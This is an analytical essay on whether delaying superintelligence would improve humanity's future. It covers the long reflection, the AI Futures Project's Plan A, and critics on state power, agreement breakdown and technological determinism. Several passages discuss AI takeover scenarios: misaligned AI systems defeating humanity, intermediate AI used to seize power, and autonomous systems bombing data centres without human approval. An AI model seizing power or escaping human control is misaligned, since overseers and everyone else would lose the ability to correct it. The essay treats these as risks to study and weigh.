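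MacAskill expects space resources to go by default to whoever claims them first, and notes that it remains unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty. He expects the question of ownership to seem urgent only late in the intelligence explosion, perhaps a few years before widespread settlement begins. Slowing AI development during those years would give negotiators more time when they were most likely to use it, whereas an extra year before anyone took the question seriously might achieve little.

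Lawmakers could also make early decisions temporary. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, and proposes that new laws and institutions lapse unless someone renews them. Intelsat's interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. During an intelligence explosion, however, 20 years could bring two centuries' worth of technological change, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation.

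### Public debate and moral examination

Voters have had little say in how AI systems should behave when authorities conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how confident must the system be before it refuses? Developers can answer such questions in a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. In a very fast transition, a few companies or officials could decide these questions before most people had heard of them. With more time, legislatures could hold hearings and candidates could campaign on them.

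To debate AI, the public needs information as well as time. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo says that companies should publish how they train their models and exactly which values they put into them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if change is gradual and each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

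Extra time could also help people notice moral errors before they become permanent. AI companies have reasons to train their systems to want to serve, or to deny having feelings whether or not they have them. People would then have to judge whether it is acceptable to create a being and choose its desires to suit its owner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to breeding chickens that grow as fast as possible and have no say over their lives.

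Questions about consciousness may be intrinsically hard, partly because there is no agreed test for it, and a few more years might not answer them. But debate could still lead people to doubt their first answer and so avoid writing it into permanent law.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for examining moral views is the long reflection. *What is existential security*, which collects passages from Ord's book *The Precipice* with commentary, describes his three-phase strategy for humanity. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of an existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year would leave less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 years. The long reflection comes second, and then humanity works to achieve its potential.

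MacAskill suggested in 2018 that the second phase might take "a million years", according to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The researcher Wei Dai has written of it taking thousands or millions of years. The idea of a long reflection gives MacAskill another reason to prevent extinction over the next few centuries, because humanity can correct its moral views only if it survives.

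A ten-year slowdown could therefore at most help keep a long reflection possible, by preventing irreversible choices before people are ready to make them. It would not itself be a long reflection, nor would it bring existential security on its own. Preventing premature choices is a more modest aim than discovering the right values, and a more plausible one for a decade.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach a long reflection, sustain it or use it to find the way to the best future. He considers the idea untenable unless these doubts can be answered well. Sustaining it looks especially hard because someone would have to keep impatient groups, possibly for thousands of years, from settling other star systems or building whatever minds they liked. An authority strong enough to do that could itself become a form of lock-in.

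### Could aligned superintelligence do this work instead?

An aligned superintelligence might make much of this preparation unnecessary. It could draft laws on digital minds, test voting systems in simulations and examine moral arguments far faster than any philosopher. Reflection might then take months, and delay would only deprive people of the best adviser they could have. On this view, alignment is the only problem humans must solve before building it.

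MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this reply. They see limited value in searching for drugs by hand shortly before AI can do it better. They also think nanotechnology and tools for changing human preferences will probably arrive late enough for most preparation to wait. But they argue that people cannot leave a problem to superintelligence if it arises too early, or if the chance to solve it will have passed by then.

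People in a government or an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, and they would then control any later superintelligence. AI could also disrupt public reasoning before it is good enough to help society manage the disruption. A slowdown would give society more time to set up safeguards, though it could also prolong the period in which a small group controls these AI systems.

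Precedents can settle how a problem will be handled before the problem arises. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years nearly unchanged. Slowing AI would not postpone those talks, so anyone who wanted to influence them would have to act now.

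The clearest reason to slow AI development is that some preparations take time. Superintelligence might not make it much faster to negotiate a treaty, found an institution or train an official. Replacing irresponsible leaders also takes time, and the people in office when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it. If a country needs five years to prepare but has only two, a three-year delay could give it enough time.

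Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their future position. The United States and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. A slowdown would help if the countries used the time to sign an agreement, but the likely winner might become clear before they did.

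Even if superintelligence arrives in time, people have to use it well. Politicians already choose many advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, and they might ignore correct advice or prefer a system that flatters them. MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much. Good advice may also be available only to a few leaders, while everyone else has to accept the results.

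These criteria support early preparation more strongly than slowing AI across the board. MacAskill and Moorhouse want some AI tools sooner, including fact-checkers, forecasters and policy advisers. A slowdown that delayed those tools would lose some of the benefit of the added time. Countries could also postpone a decision without postponing the technology, for example by banning missions to other star systems until they have used superintelligence to think about how to divide the resources there. They would still have to negotiate the ban in time, and it would have to hold.

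### What Plan A would do with ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for using a slowdown to prepare. Axios reported that six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, published it in July 2026. The table, based on Astral Codex Ten's account, shows how the scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Period | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States and China trace nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect | Let both countries regulate AI without fear of losing a race |
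| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together | Make progress safely and give the whole world access |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts | Put these systems to work on alignment and other problems while humans can still contain them |
| Before the handover | People debate which values AI should have and whose orders it should follow | Decide what AI should be aligned with |
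| Around 2040 | Aligned AI systems take control of nuclear weapons, while humans keep running ordinary policy | Prevent wars, coups and a collapse of the agreement |
| 2040 or later | AI systems develop superintelligence when they are confident that it will be safe | Help human governments plan the long-term future |

Under the chip agreement, each country could inspect the other's data centres, so neither would have to trust the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Each country would continue to regulate its own companies.

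Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez and Cox that the plan has four principles: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible. He would like companies to automate AI research last, not first as they do now. The public would then know roughly what AI could do before it became far more powerful. To keep progress reversible, countries would destroy the data centres built under the agreement if the agreement broke down, because the extra computing power would otherwise make a renewed race even faster.

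The plan uses the time for all four kinds of preparation, but not equally. Governments gain technical capacity by monitoring data centres, and new laws restrict the fastest economic growth to special zones under international supervision. For public deliberation, the hope is that trustworthy AI forecasters will show voters and politicians where different policies lead. Astral Codex Ten calls this part a "pleasant fantasy". Much depends on it, because better forecasts do not oblige anyone to act on them.

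Plan A uses its ten years mainly to make AI safe and distribute power, and gives less time to examining moral questions. The debate about values would probably end with each country, company or person choosing values for its own AI systems, which would then bargain over any conflicts. After 2040, superintelligences would solve whatever philosophical problems can be solved and help decide how to divide the galaxies. Plan A therefore leaves much of the work of a long reflection to them. Whether this is wise depends heavily on the values people have given them by then.

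The pause could be extended if alignment remained unsolved, and Astral Codex Ten would accept a wait until 2100 if aligned AI systems advised it. Plan A puts the probability that governments adopt it or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Whether Plan A leaves time to adapt

Life would still change quickly under Plan A. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments then cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power and letting countries trade their allowances. Only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Everyone else depends on a "citizen's dividend", which according to Astral Codex Ten rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. The dividend automatically follows the supply of computing power. A legislature would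 struggle to keep up if it had to vote on each increase.

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment under the project's announcement. That is an average of 70% a year. At 3% a year, the same growth would take nearly 180 years, and a century would bring only a 19-fold increase. By this crude measure, Plan A's slow decade is more compressed than the "century in a decade" that worried MacAskill and Moorhouse.

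However, output is an imperfect guide to how much people must decide. If robots built a million similar flats, output would rise greatly, but people would face few new moral questions. Plan A also delays the decisions hardest to reverse, including the creation of superintelligence and the handover of nuclear weapons. Voters could respond to a badly designed dividend at the next election, and the United States would hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 before any handover. In the one-year transition Larsen uses for comparison, there might be no presidential election.

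Rodriguez asks Kokotajlo whether people could keep up. He replies that society would change more slowly than the speed of AI suggests, because humans would still think at their normal pace. Change would still be very rapid by human standards, because their AI assistants would think 100 times faster. He expects many of today's ideologies to disappear and the political factions of 2037 to fight over entirely different issues. A public going through such change might examine its values more openly than before, but it might also have no stable views to draw on when the plan requires a decision about what AI should value.

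Ten years gives institutions much more time than one year would, but it is still short by their standards. Intelsat, for example, took nine years to get from its interim agreements to its permanent ones. Plan A proposes using AI to speed up the institutions as well, so its success depends partly on the kind of help that MacAskill and Moorhouse say people cannot always count on.

Some people who want more time favour Plan S, an alternative in the same scenario that aims to delay for more than 25 years. One of Plan A's authors, replying to readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement, says Plan S might be the better plan. The author suggests that a few more decades could bring better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors and a rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe. One reader would use the time to raise human intelligence, but the author thinks a large rise across the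 whole population is almost impossible within 30 years. The author also warns that a longer wait could leave the world worse prepared, for example if people with enhanced minds raced to superintelligence faster.

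## The case that delay entrenches present institutions and values

Extra time improves the future only if the people who control it use it well and then give up any special powers. Critics of a slowdown doubt they would. A government strong enough to hold back AI might keep its new authority for good. A long period of deliberation could stop the experiments that people learn from, and the present generation might use the time to make its moral mistakes permanent. Any of these would lower F, even if the slowdown raised S.

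### Authority that outlasts its purpose

In his 2025 essay for Forethought on making the future better, MacAskill discusses two ways to make it possible to slow the intelligence explosion. One country or coalition could get far enough ahead of its rivals to stop and start development as it liked, or several governments could build advanced AI in a single joint project. He wants a slowdown, but he sees a strong risk that either approach would create one extremely powerful entity and make autocracy more likely.

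Such a project could turn into something like a world government without anyone planning it. The project's leaders would have to decide whom the superintelligence obeys, and the obvious choice would be the project's own board. The board would then settle whatever the system's written rules left unclear. If AI soon did more than 99% of the work in the economy, the board could decide what happened to everyone else. It might hand power back, but nobody could force it to. Even a democracy could become autocratic once its rulers no longer needed citizens as workers or soldiers.

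MacAskill therefore prefers arrangements that divide power. These include a leading country with several AI companies and strong protections against a coup, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, and a fully global project. He also suggests that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, under the oversight of more than one branch of government.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, is partly an attempt to divide power among companies and countries. It projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. The dispute is over whether governments would use the plan's controls to spread power or to keep it for themselves.

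### The dispute over Plan A and state power

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A guards against the wrong danger. The AI Futures Project quotes and answers him in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He argues that states have been responsible for more of history's horrors than businesses have, so moving power from companies to governments is no solution. The plan's inspectors would look for countries that break the agreement rather than governments that abuse it. He thinks a repressive state would want the taps on data-centre networks and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute.

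The AI Futures Project replies that the US government already has most of this power. It can see into data centres, and the president can commandeer a company's output under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what only the US government can see now. The plan would also leave AI companies privately owned.

One reader objected that a president who exercises such powers today uses up political capital and may lose in court. This is a good objection, because the difficulty of using a power often limits it. An official with a control already in place can abuse it more easily than one who first has to fight a company in public. Publicity helps only where voters, courts or rival governments can act on what they learn, and Krier doubts that the Chinese state would let the public see what its regulators do. In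 the same discussion, one of the plan's authors conceded that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a real downside for anyone who expects them to use that role badly.

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn worries most about surveillance. If most business, engineering and politics come to depend on AI, a government that can read what passes through data centres can read almost everything. Plan A would let some consumer services delete users' conversations at once, but 1a3orn calculates that the vast majority of computing power would have no such protection. The two countries would have strong reasons to obey the limits on computing, because each could destroy the other's data centres, but no comparable reason to obey the privacy rules.

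A reader of 1a3orn's critique argued more generally that every plan to slow AI while spreading power has a similar version that leaves power with whoever carries it out, and that the governments in charge would always prefer that version. One of Plan A's authors replied that the same is true of every other proposal, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, is much less bad than a single global dictator. The author added that the plan could also work with stronger privacy rules and without its ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The reader was not persuaded that governments would choose the better version, and thought that only a much longer shutdown could avoid the problem.

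Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, defends its controls on chips in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares them to American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register, submit to inspections and record their sales. These rules annoy doctors and patients but have not produced a police state. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. It would not affect existing phones and laptops, which are far too weak to matter. In January 2026, the Trump administration introduced several chip controls, including checks on customers, and few of Plan A's current critics seem to have noticed.

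Alexander's comparison answers the claim that any control of chips leads to dictatorship, but it is a weaker answer to 1a3orn, who is concerned about what the chips process. Alexander also admits that a less idealistic government could pass the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, without the parts that spread it, such as the duty to publish algorithms.

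The design of the controls could make this kind of abuse harder. Under Plan A, each of a few powers could shut down computing for everyone, itself included. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this is much safer than letting a government cut off its opponents while exempting itself, according to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A ruler who wanted to silence a rival party would gain little from a switch that also stopped the ruler's own AI. But the plan's national regulators would still decide what each company could train, and a government could use that power selectively.

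Mowshowitz summarises a more general criticism from Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of Plan A, that readers can't easily tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are predictions. This criticism applies to the countries that jointly run the agreement, though Ngo's point is not specifically about state power. In the scenario, these countries choose wisely which training methods to prohibit. 1a3orn points out that the plan contains no voting rules that would lead them to choose wisely, and that one passage leaves the choice to a majority of nations weighted by bargaining power. That would give today's strongest states the most say over what AI becomes.

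Mowshowitz replies that critics compare Plan A with an imaginary world in which AI develops freely and nothing goes seriously wrong. If superintelligence arrives by 2030 without a slowdown, it could concentrate power in one company or government within months. Buterin makes a similar point, but says he doesn't know whether AI will develop that way. If AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, the plan's new powers would have drawbacks and little benefit.

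### If the agreement breaks down

Tom Davidson is more sympathetic to Plan A, but argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a failed agreement could leave the world in more danger than no agreement. The plan restrains AI software while the supply of chips keeps growing, so computing power rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that began after the agreement broke down would therefore be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or a day in 2040.

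Whoever broke the agreement first might then gain a lasting advantage before anyone else could respond. Davidson adds that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in chips and algorithms. He thinks that if China won the race that followed, the likely result would be a single global dictator, which he regards as the worst possible concentration of power.

A reader replying to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubted the speed-up because some research steps take a fixed amount of time. More chips won't shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. This objection makes a one-day intelligence explosion much less plausible, but one lasting a few months could still be too fast for rival governments.

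Under Plan A, the threat of mutual destruction of computing power would deter violations. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, where the US could do the same. Each country's chips would also stop unless the other country kept sending them permission to continue. Davidson doubts that leaders would carry out the threat. To prevent a quick recovery, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The victim of a violation would lose its own data centres too, and the violator might already have copied its best models elsewhere.

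Davidson suggests that governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres whenever they detected a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but only because people could no longer change their minds, so enforcement can itself become a form of lock-in. Davidson would rather limit chip production first and let software improve slowly, since countries could add chips later but would be reluctant to destroy them. He still believes that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

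### Deliberation that suppresses experiment

The long reflection is a proposed period of deliberation before humanity makes irreversible choices. The economist Robin Hanson called it a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 blog post. Many small choices by many people can add up within a few decades to changes that are too expensive to reverse. Nobody chose to make whole cities depend on cars, for example, but undoing that dependence now would be enormously expensive. A government that wanted to prevent all such changes would therefore have to control far more than AI and space travel.

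Societies learn what works partly by trying different laws, technologies and ways of life and seeing which last. A worldwide authority that approved only the changes it understood would stop many of these trials. Its leaders might then take the absence of alternatives as proof that their own arrangements were best. After a few generations, almost everyone with influence would owe that influence to the system and have little reason to end it.

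Supporters of the long reflection can answer that it need not restrict everything. Ord presents it as one of many things humanity would be doing at the time, and the essential restriction is on irrevocable steps. MacAskill gives an example of a narrow rule, in which new space treaties would allow travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, only by international agreement, with an exception for verified scientific missions. People could still experiment with laws, families, religions and cities on Earth.

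A narrow rule works well for a single irreversible act, such as claiming a galaxy, but not for the gradual change that concerns Hanson. Supporters must either accept that some lasting changes will happen without anyone's approval or give the authorities more control. Accepting such changes seems much safer, though it makes the long reflection a weaker safeguard than its name suggests.

Krier makes a related objection to Plan A. He believes societies should mostly proceed by trial and error, except with a few dangers such as engineered diseases. People know much more about AI today than they would if developers had stopped at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. The AI Futures Project agrees, which is why, under its plan, developers keep raising capabilities to about the highest level humans can control before they pause. It argues that ten years at a slower pace would allow more trial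 and error than a few months of racing, and that outside researchers could study the results because companies would have to publish their methods.

This is a fair reply about learning from existing AI systems, but the plan deliberately discourages experiments with new algorithms, because companies that must publish every new algorithm have less to gain from inventing one. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because nobody can take back a discovery. Anyone who thinks better algorithms would also make AI safer or cheaper will count it as a loss.

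A longer slowdown could create pressure for much stricter limits. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader warned that researchers might discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, so controls on data centres would not be enough. The reader wanted security clearances for advanced research, criminal penalties for spreading it and, ideally, a ban on training new AI researchers. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits on speech would probably damage the public's ability to judge the risks, but was open to them if someone found a way to reduce that harm. Another reader noted that the American and Chinese governments would both know the secret methods and could use them without telling each other. Secrecy could therefore provide more time but exclude the public, who were supposed to benefit from that time, from the debate.

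### Whose values gain the time

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the usual case for delay depends on favouring the human species. That case holds that delay lowers the risk of human extinction from AI, and that preventing human extinction matters far more than reaching a good future slightly sooner. But AI systems that replaced humanity might build a rich civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nothing of value. Someone who cares impartially about welfare therefore has to ask how good the AI civilisation would be.

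The approximation S × F assigns no value to futures in which humanity does not survive, and Barnett's argument concerns those futures. Let G be their average value. If a slowdown raises S by five percentage points and changes nothing else, the gain is 5% of the difference between F and G. With F at 10%, that is 0.5 points if G is zero, 0.25 points if G is 5%, and nothing if G is also 10%. Barnett's argument therefore weakens the case for slowing AI to protect survival, but the benefit of a rise in F is still S times the increase. For someone who accepts his argument, a slowdown's effect on quality matters more relative to its effect on survival.

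Several readers rejected the argument. One replied that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and that people should be very unsure whether AI systems matter morally. This reader was also comfortable valuing the continuation of human civilisation for its own sake. Another argued that AI systems would probably care about different things, so the future would be worse by human standards. Barnett asked whose standards those were, since people disagree with one another and with earlier generations. He thinks an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than a human one.

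Neither side can settle this by assigning the burden of proof. But uncertainty about AI minds can be a reason to wait if people can learn more about them in the meantime, since creating billions of them may be hard to undo. Barnett accepts that an impartial case for delay is possible, for example if AI systems would lack experiences or misaligned ones would cause great suffering, but he complains that people rarely make this case in detail.

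One of Barnett's replies to a reader bears more directly on F. The reader wanted a pause to "set up" future AI systems more thoughtfully, and suggested using the time to give them cooperative instincts and build better ways for them to work together. Barnett answered that people would not necessarily use the extra time this way. They might instead align AI more closely with human interests in ways that preserve existing prejudices, protect the current social order and leave less room for moral variety. The controls needed to enforce a pause could also be much more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons.

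Barnett adds that a ten-year delay in medical progress could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people now alive. This figure is high, because about 60 million people die each year, or roughly 600 million in a decade, and even very advanced medicine would not immediately prevent all of those deaths. A much smaller number would still be an enormous harm to people now alive.

A fast transition also has the problem of flawed values, because today's companies and governments would choose what AI systems value, with less outside scrutiny than in a slowdown. Barnett thinks the default pace could allow more diversity and freedom. That depends on how many developers kept competing and how much freedom they gave their systems. Delay entrenches values more than speed does only if people use the added years to defend their views rather than question them.

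One of MacAskill's proposals would meet part of Barnett's objection, because the slowdown would not rest on human interests alone. MacAskill suggests that governments could slow the intelligence explosion by giving AI systems rights to decent treatment and to payment for their work. Barnett also prefers to use legal rights to bring AI systems peacefully into society. These rights would make development more expensive, give AI systems less reason to seize power, and establish a habit of treating them well in case they turn out to matter morally. MacAskill admits that countries would probably need an international agreement, which would be very hard to enforce.

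### When preserving institutions is the aim

For conservatives, a slowdown that helps existing institutions last can be a benefit in itself. Brad Littlejohn of the American think tank American Compass makes this case in a 2026 essay. He objects to a government adviser's proposal to let AI spread, wait for problems and then pass laws to fix them. Littlejohn argues that this treats society like software that a company can repair with an update, when people may not be able to restore a habit of self-government or a way of raising children once they have lost it.

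Littlejohn's main principle, which he takes from the political thinkers Richard Hooker and Edmund Burke, is that those who want radical change should have to justify it, because a working institution is easier to destroy than to rebuild. He thinks AI developers have not done so. He also cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that slowing a change can be worthwhile even when nobody can prevent it, because "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". Littlejohn does not expect to stop AI, but he wants laws and customs to have time to adjust and developers to favour tools that strengthen human agency.

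His argument gives a reason to count some entrenchment as a gain. If courts, families and elected legislatures embody knowledge that is hard to write down, replacing them quickly could lower F even if their replacements seemed better in theory. Entrenchment of this kind also preserves options, because a later generation can still reform a parliament but may be unable to recreate one after AI has taken over its work.

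But this principle protects bad institutions as well as good ones. A defender of slavery could have used it to demand that abolitionists prove freedom would work. Littlejohn is convinced that AI systems only imitate living minds, whereas Barnett thinks they could matter as much as people do. If Barnett is right, a slowdown that preserved today's property law would preserve an injustice. Hooker's rule could also count against parts of a slowdown. Tracking nearly all the world's AI chips would itself be a radical innovation, so those who propose it would have to show that the new authority was safe.

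### Commitments that expire

MacAskill's proposal that new laws and institutions expire unless renewed is also a remedy for entrenchment. He thinks it is especially suitable where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with AI rights, space resources and the governance of a project to build advanced AI. Jefferson wanted laws to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belonged to the living. He wrote to James Madison that enforcing a law for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

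An expiry date has little effect if renewal is routine. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Officials had grown used to the powers, and the agencies that held them could argue for keeping them. The expiry date did force Congress to debate the powers and vote on them again, which a permanent law would not have done.

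Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones behind the Intelsat satellite network, but only after nine years. The countries that had joined on temporary terms had a reason to insist on new ones, and the United States still wanted their cooperation. This is an encouraging example of renegotiation, but it doesn't show that a powerful institution will shut down on a fixed date.

An agreement to slow AI development is more likely to end on its expiry date if several parties can enforce that date and at least one of them expects to gain from the expiry. This condition could fail if one government became dominant during the slowdown, because it could then ignore the date or dictate the terms of renewal. It would help to require each legislature to vote on every renewal, with a larger majority each time, and to give the monitoring agency no say in the decision.

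The monitoring equipment has to expire along with the law, because a later government can quietly reuse any taps left on the cables after the statute lapses. Plan A's chips would stop working when permission from abroad ran out. Engineers could try to build monitoring devices that likewise stopped working unless several countries reauthorised them, but someone would still have to check that no country had installed a substitute.

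MacAskill's alternative is for the law to expire after a set amount of AI computation instead of on a calendar date, but that amount could be used up very quickly. Suppose governments set it at 20 years' worth of computation at the rate of the year they passed the law. Davidson cites a fivefold yearly increase in computing power for the first years of Plan A. At that pace, the law would expire after a little over two years, which might be too soon for negotiators to agree on a replacement. Whoever controlled the supply of chips could also hasten or delay the law's expiry.

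Governments could instead tie special powers to events. MacAskill suggests space rules that take effect only once an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. Buterin proposes that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both sides more open to slowing down. The same method could end a slowdown if the dangers failed to appear. Mowshowitz likes Buterin's idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have ignored many supposed red lines before.

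If the limits on AI development expired on the same day as the powers that enforced them, Davidson's problem would return. Every country would know the date in advance and could stockpile chips for the race that followed. To avoid this, the limits would have to loosen in stages, and the powers to search, monitor and punish would have to come up for renewal more often.

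## The case that delay only postpones the same transition

Some people think a slowdown would only make humanity go through much the same transition later, leaving F unchanged, whereas supporters and critics of a slowdown both assume that the added years change something. Some who hold this view think economic and physical forces dictate which technologies people build. Others think the quality of the future depends on causes that a few extra years can't alter. A related worry is that chips would accumulate during a slowdown, making the postponed transition more abrupt than the original would have been.

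### Technological determinism

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job, argue that people will invent roughly the same things in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they write that banning a technology can "only delay the inevitable". Barnett is the same researcher who objects to privileging human preferences.

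People who hold this view mainly point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Whole societies also develop in similar ways. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, tax officials and a standing army, although their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years.

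Barnett and colleagues add that governments have usually failed to suppress technologies with large advantages. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, American attempts to restrict strong encryption collapsed within five years. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Human cloning is a weak counterexample because a country that adopted it would wait decades for any advantage.

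If Whittle had given up, the world would still have had von Ohain's jet engine. By the same reasoning, an AI company that stopped alone would gain the world little time. But nobody had asked all the jet engineers to stop, so such twin inventions are weak evidence about the effect of an agreement that covers every large developer. The failed bans are more relevant, though a drawing or a computer program is much easier to hide than a frontier data centre.

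In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that societies at a similar level of development often choose different technologies. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never used wheels for transport, even though the Maya built a road over sixty miles long. Europeans lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Drago also complains that nothing could refute the determinist view. If people fail to develop a technology, determinists can say that it offered no decisive advantage, or that people will develop it eventually.

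Drago's examples are good evidence against a fixed order of invention, but weaker evidence that a technology as useful as superintelligence could be avoided for good, since Mexico eventually got carts. Even if a technology is inevitable, though, when it arrives, who owns it and what laws govern it need not be. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that delay and regulation may be possible.

To show that delay leaves F unchanged, a determinist would also have to argue that societies end up using the technology in the same way. Barnett and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that certain social structures must emerge at given stages of development. The similarity between Aztec and Spanish institutions is weak evidence for it, because two monarchies with tax officials and armies can treat their subjects very differently. Even the design of a household appliance can depend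 on who has influence at the time. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electricity industry swayed consumers decades ago.

Another reply to Mechanize, *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts determinism and treats it as a cause for alarm, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work may have little reason to treat them well. If full automation is certain to come, the protections citizens secure beforehand matter more.

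Drago describes one way timing could affect those protections. Workers will pay for AI tools that help them compete with full automation, but only while they still earn wages. If too many lose their jobs first, the market for these tools may never develop. He compares this with climate change, where the long gap between industrialisation and catastrophic warming gave governments time to subsidise renewable energy until it could compete. A slowdown could create a similar gap if it held back the systems that replace workers more than the tools that assist them. Slowing both equally would only delay the competition between them.

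### Two conditions for delay to matter

A delay can change F only if the quality of the future depends on conditions at lock-in, and the delay changes those conditions. As a rough approximation:

change in F ≈ (effect of conditions on F) × (change in conditions per year) × (years of delay)

If either of the first two terms is zero, the length of the delay makes no difference. Suppose that F is 12% if an accountable legislature controls superintelligence at lock-in and 4% if a single company does. With a 75% chance of the legislature, F is 10%. If each year of delay raised that chance by one percentage point, F would rise by 0.08 points a year. Two years of delay would more than offset a fall in survival from 80% to 79%, which requires a rise in F of about 0.13 points. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a small yearly improvement can matter when the result is permanent.

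If the company gained a point a year instead, F would fall at the same rate. If both were equally likely to use superintelligence well, delay would have no effect on F, however much the balance of power shifted.

### Quality that is already settled

Someone who puts the chance of a flourishing future at 10% may think the outcome still depends on what people do. Or they may think it is already close to settled, and the 10% reflects their uncertainty about which way. Present actions have much less influence in the second case.

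A policy that improves the odds of flourishing can have much less effect when the chance is already near zero or one. If the chance is 10%, a policy that raises the odds by a tenth adds about 0.9 percentage points. If there is instead a 90% probability that the true chance is 1%, and a 10% probability that it is 91%, the average is still 10%, but the same policy adds only about 0.16 points on average.

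*Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, by Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Fin Moorhouse (Forethought, January 2026), models this idea formally. With the numbers it uses, uncertainty about the default outcome makes work on flourishing look about half as promising, which the article calls a meaningful but not game-changing difference. If the same halving applied to a slowdown that seemed likely to raise F by 0.4 points, the expected rise would be 0.2 points, still more than the 0.13 needed in the example above.

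The same model supports working on survival. When several factors multiply, a person working on one should act as if the others will turn out well. Saving humanity is worth most in worlds where it would then flourish. If whether it would flourish is settled in advance, humanity only has to survive in those worlds for the future to go well.

But the view that nobody can predictably influence the quality of the future is hard to combine with wanting to prevent an AI takeover. Forethought points out that AI systems which defeated humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Calling that outcome worse means comparing the quality of two civilisations. Anyone who makes that comparison needs a reason not to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China.

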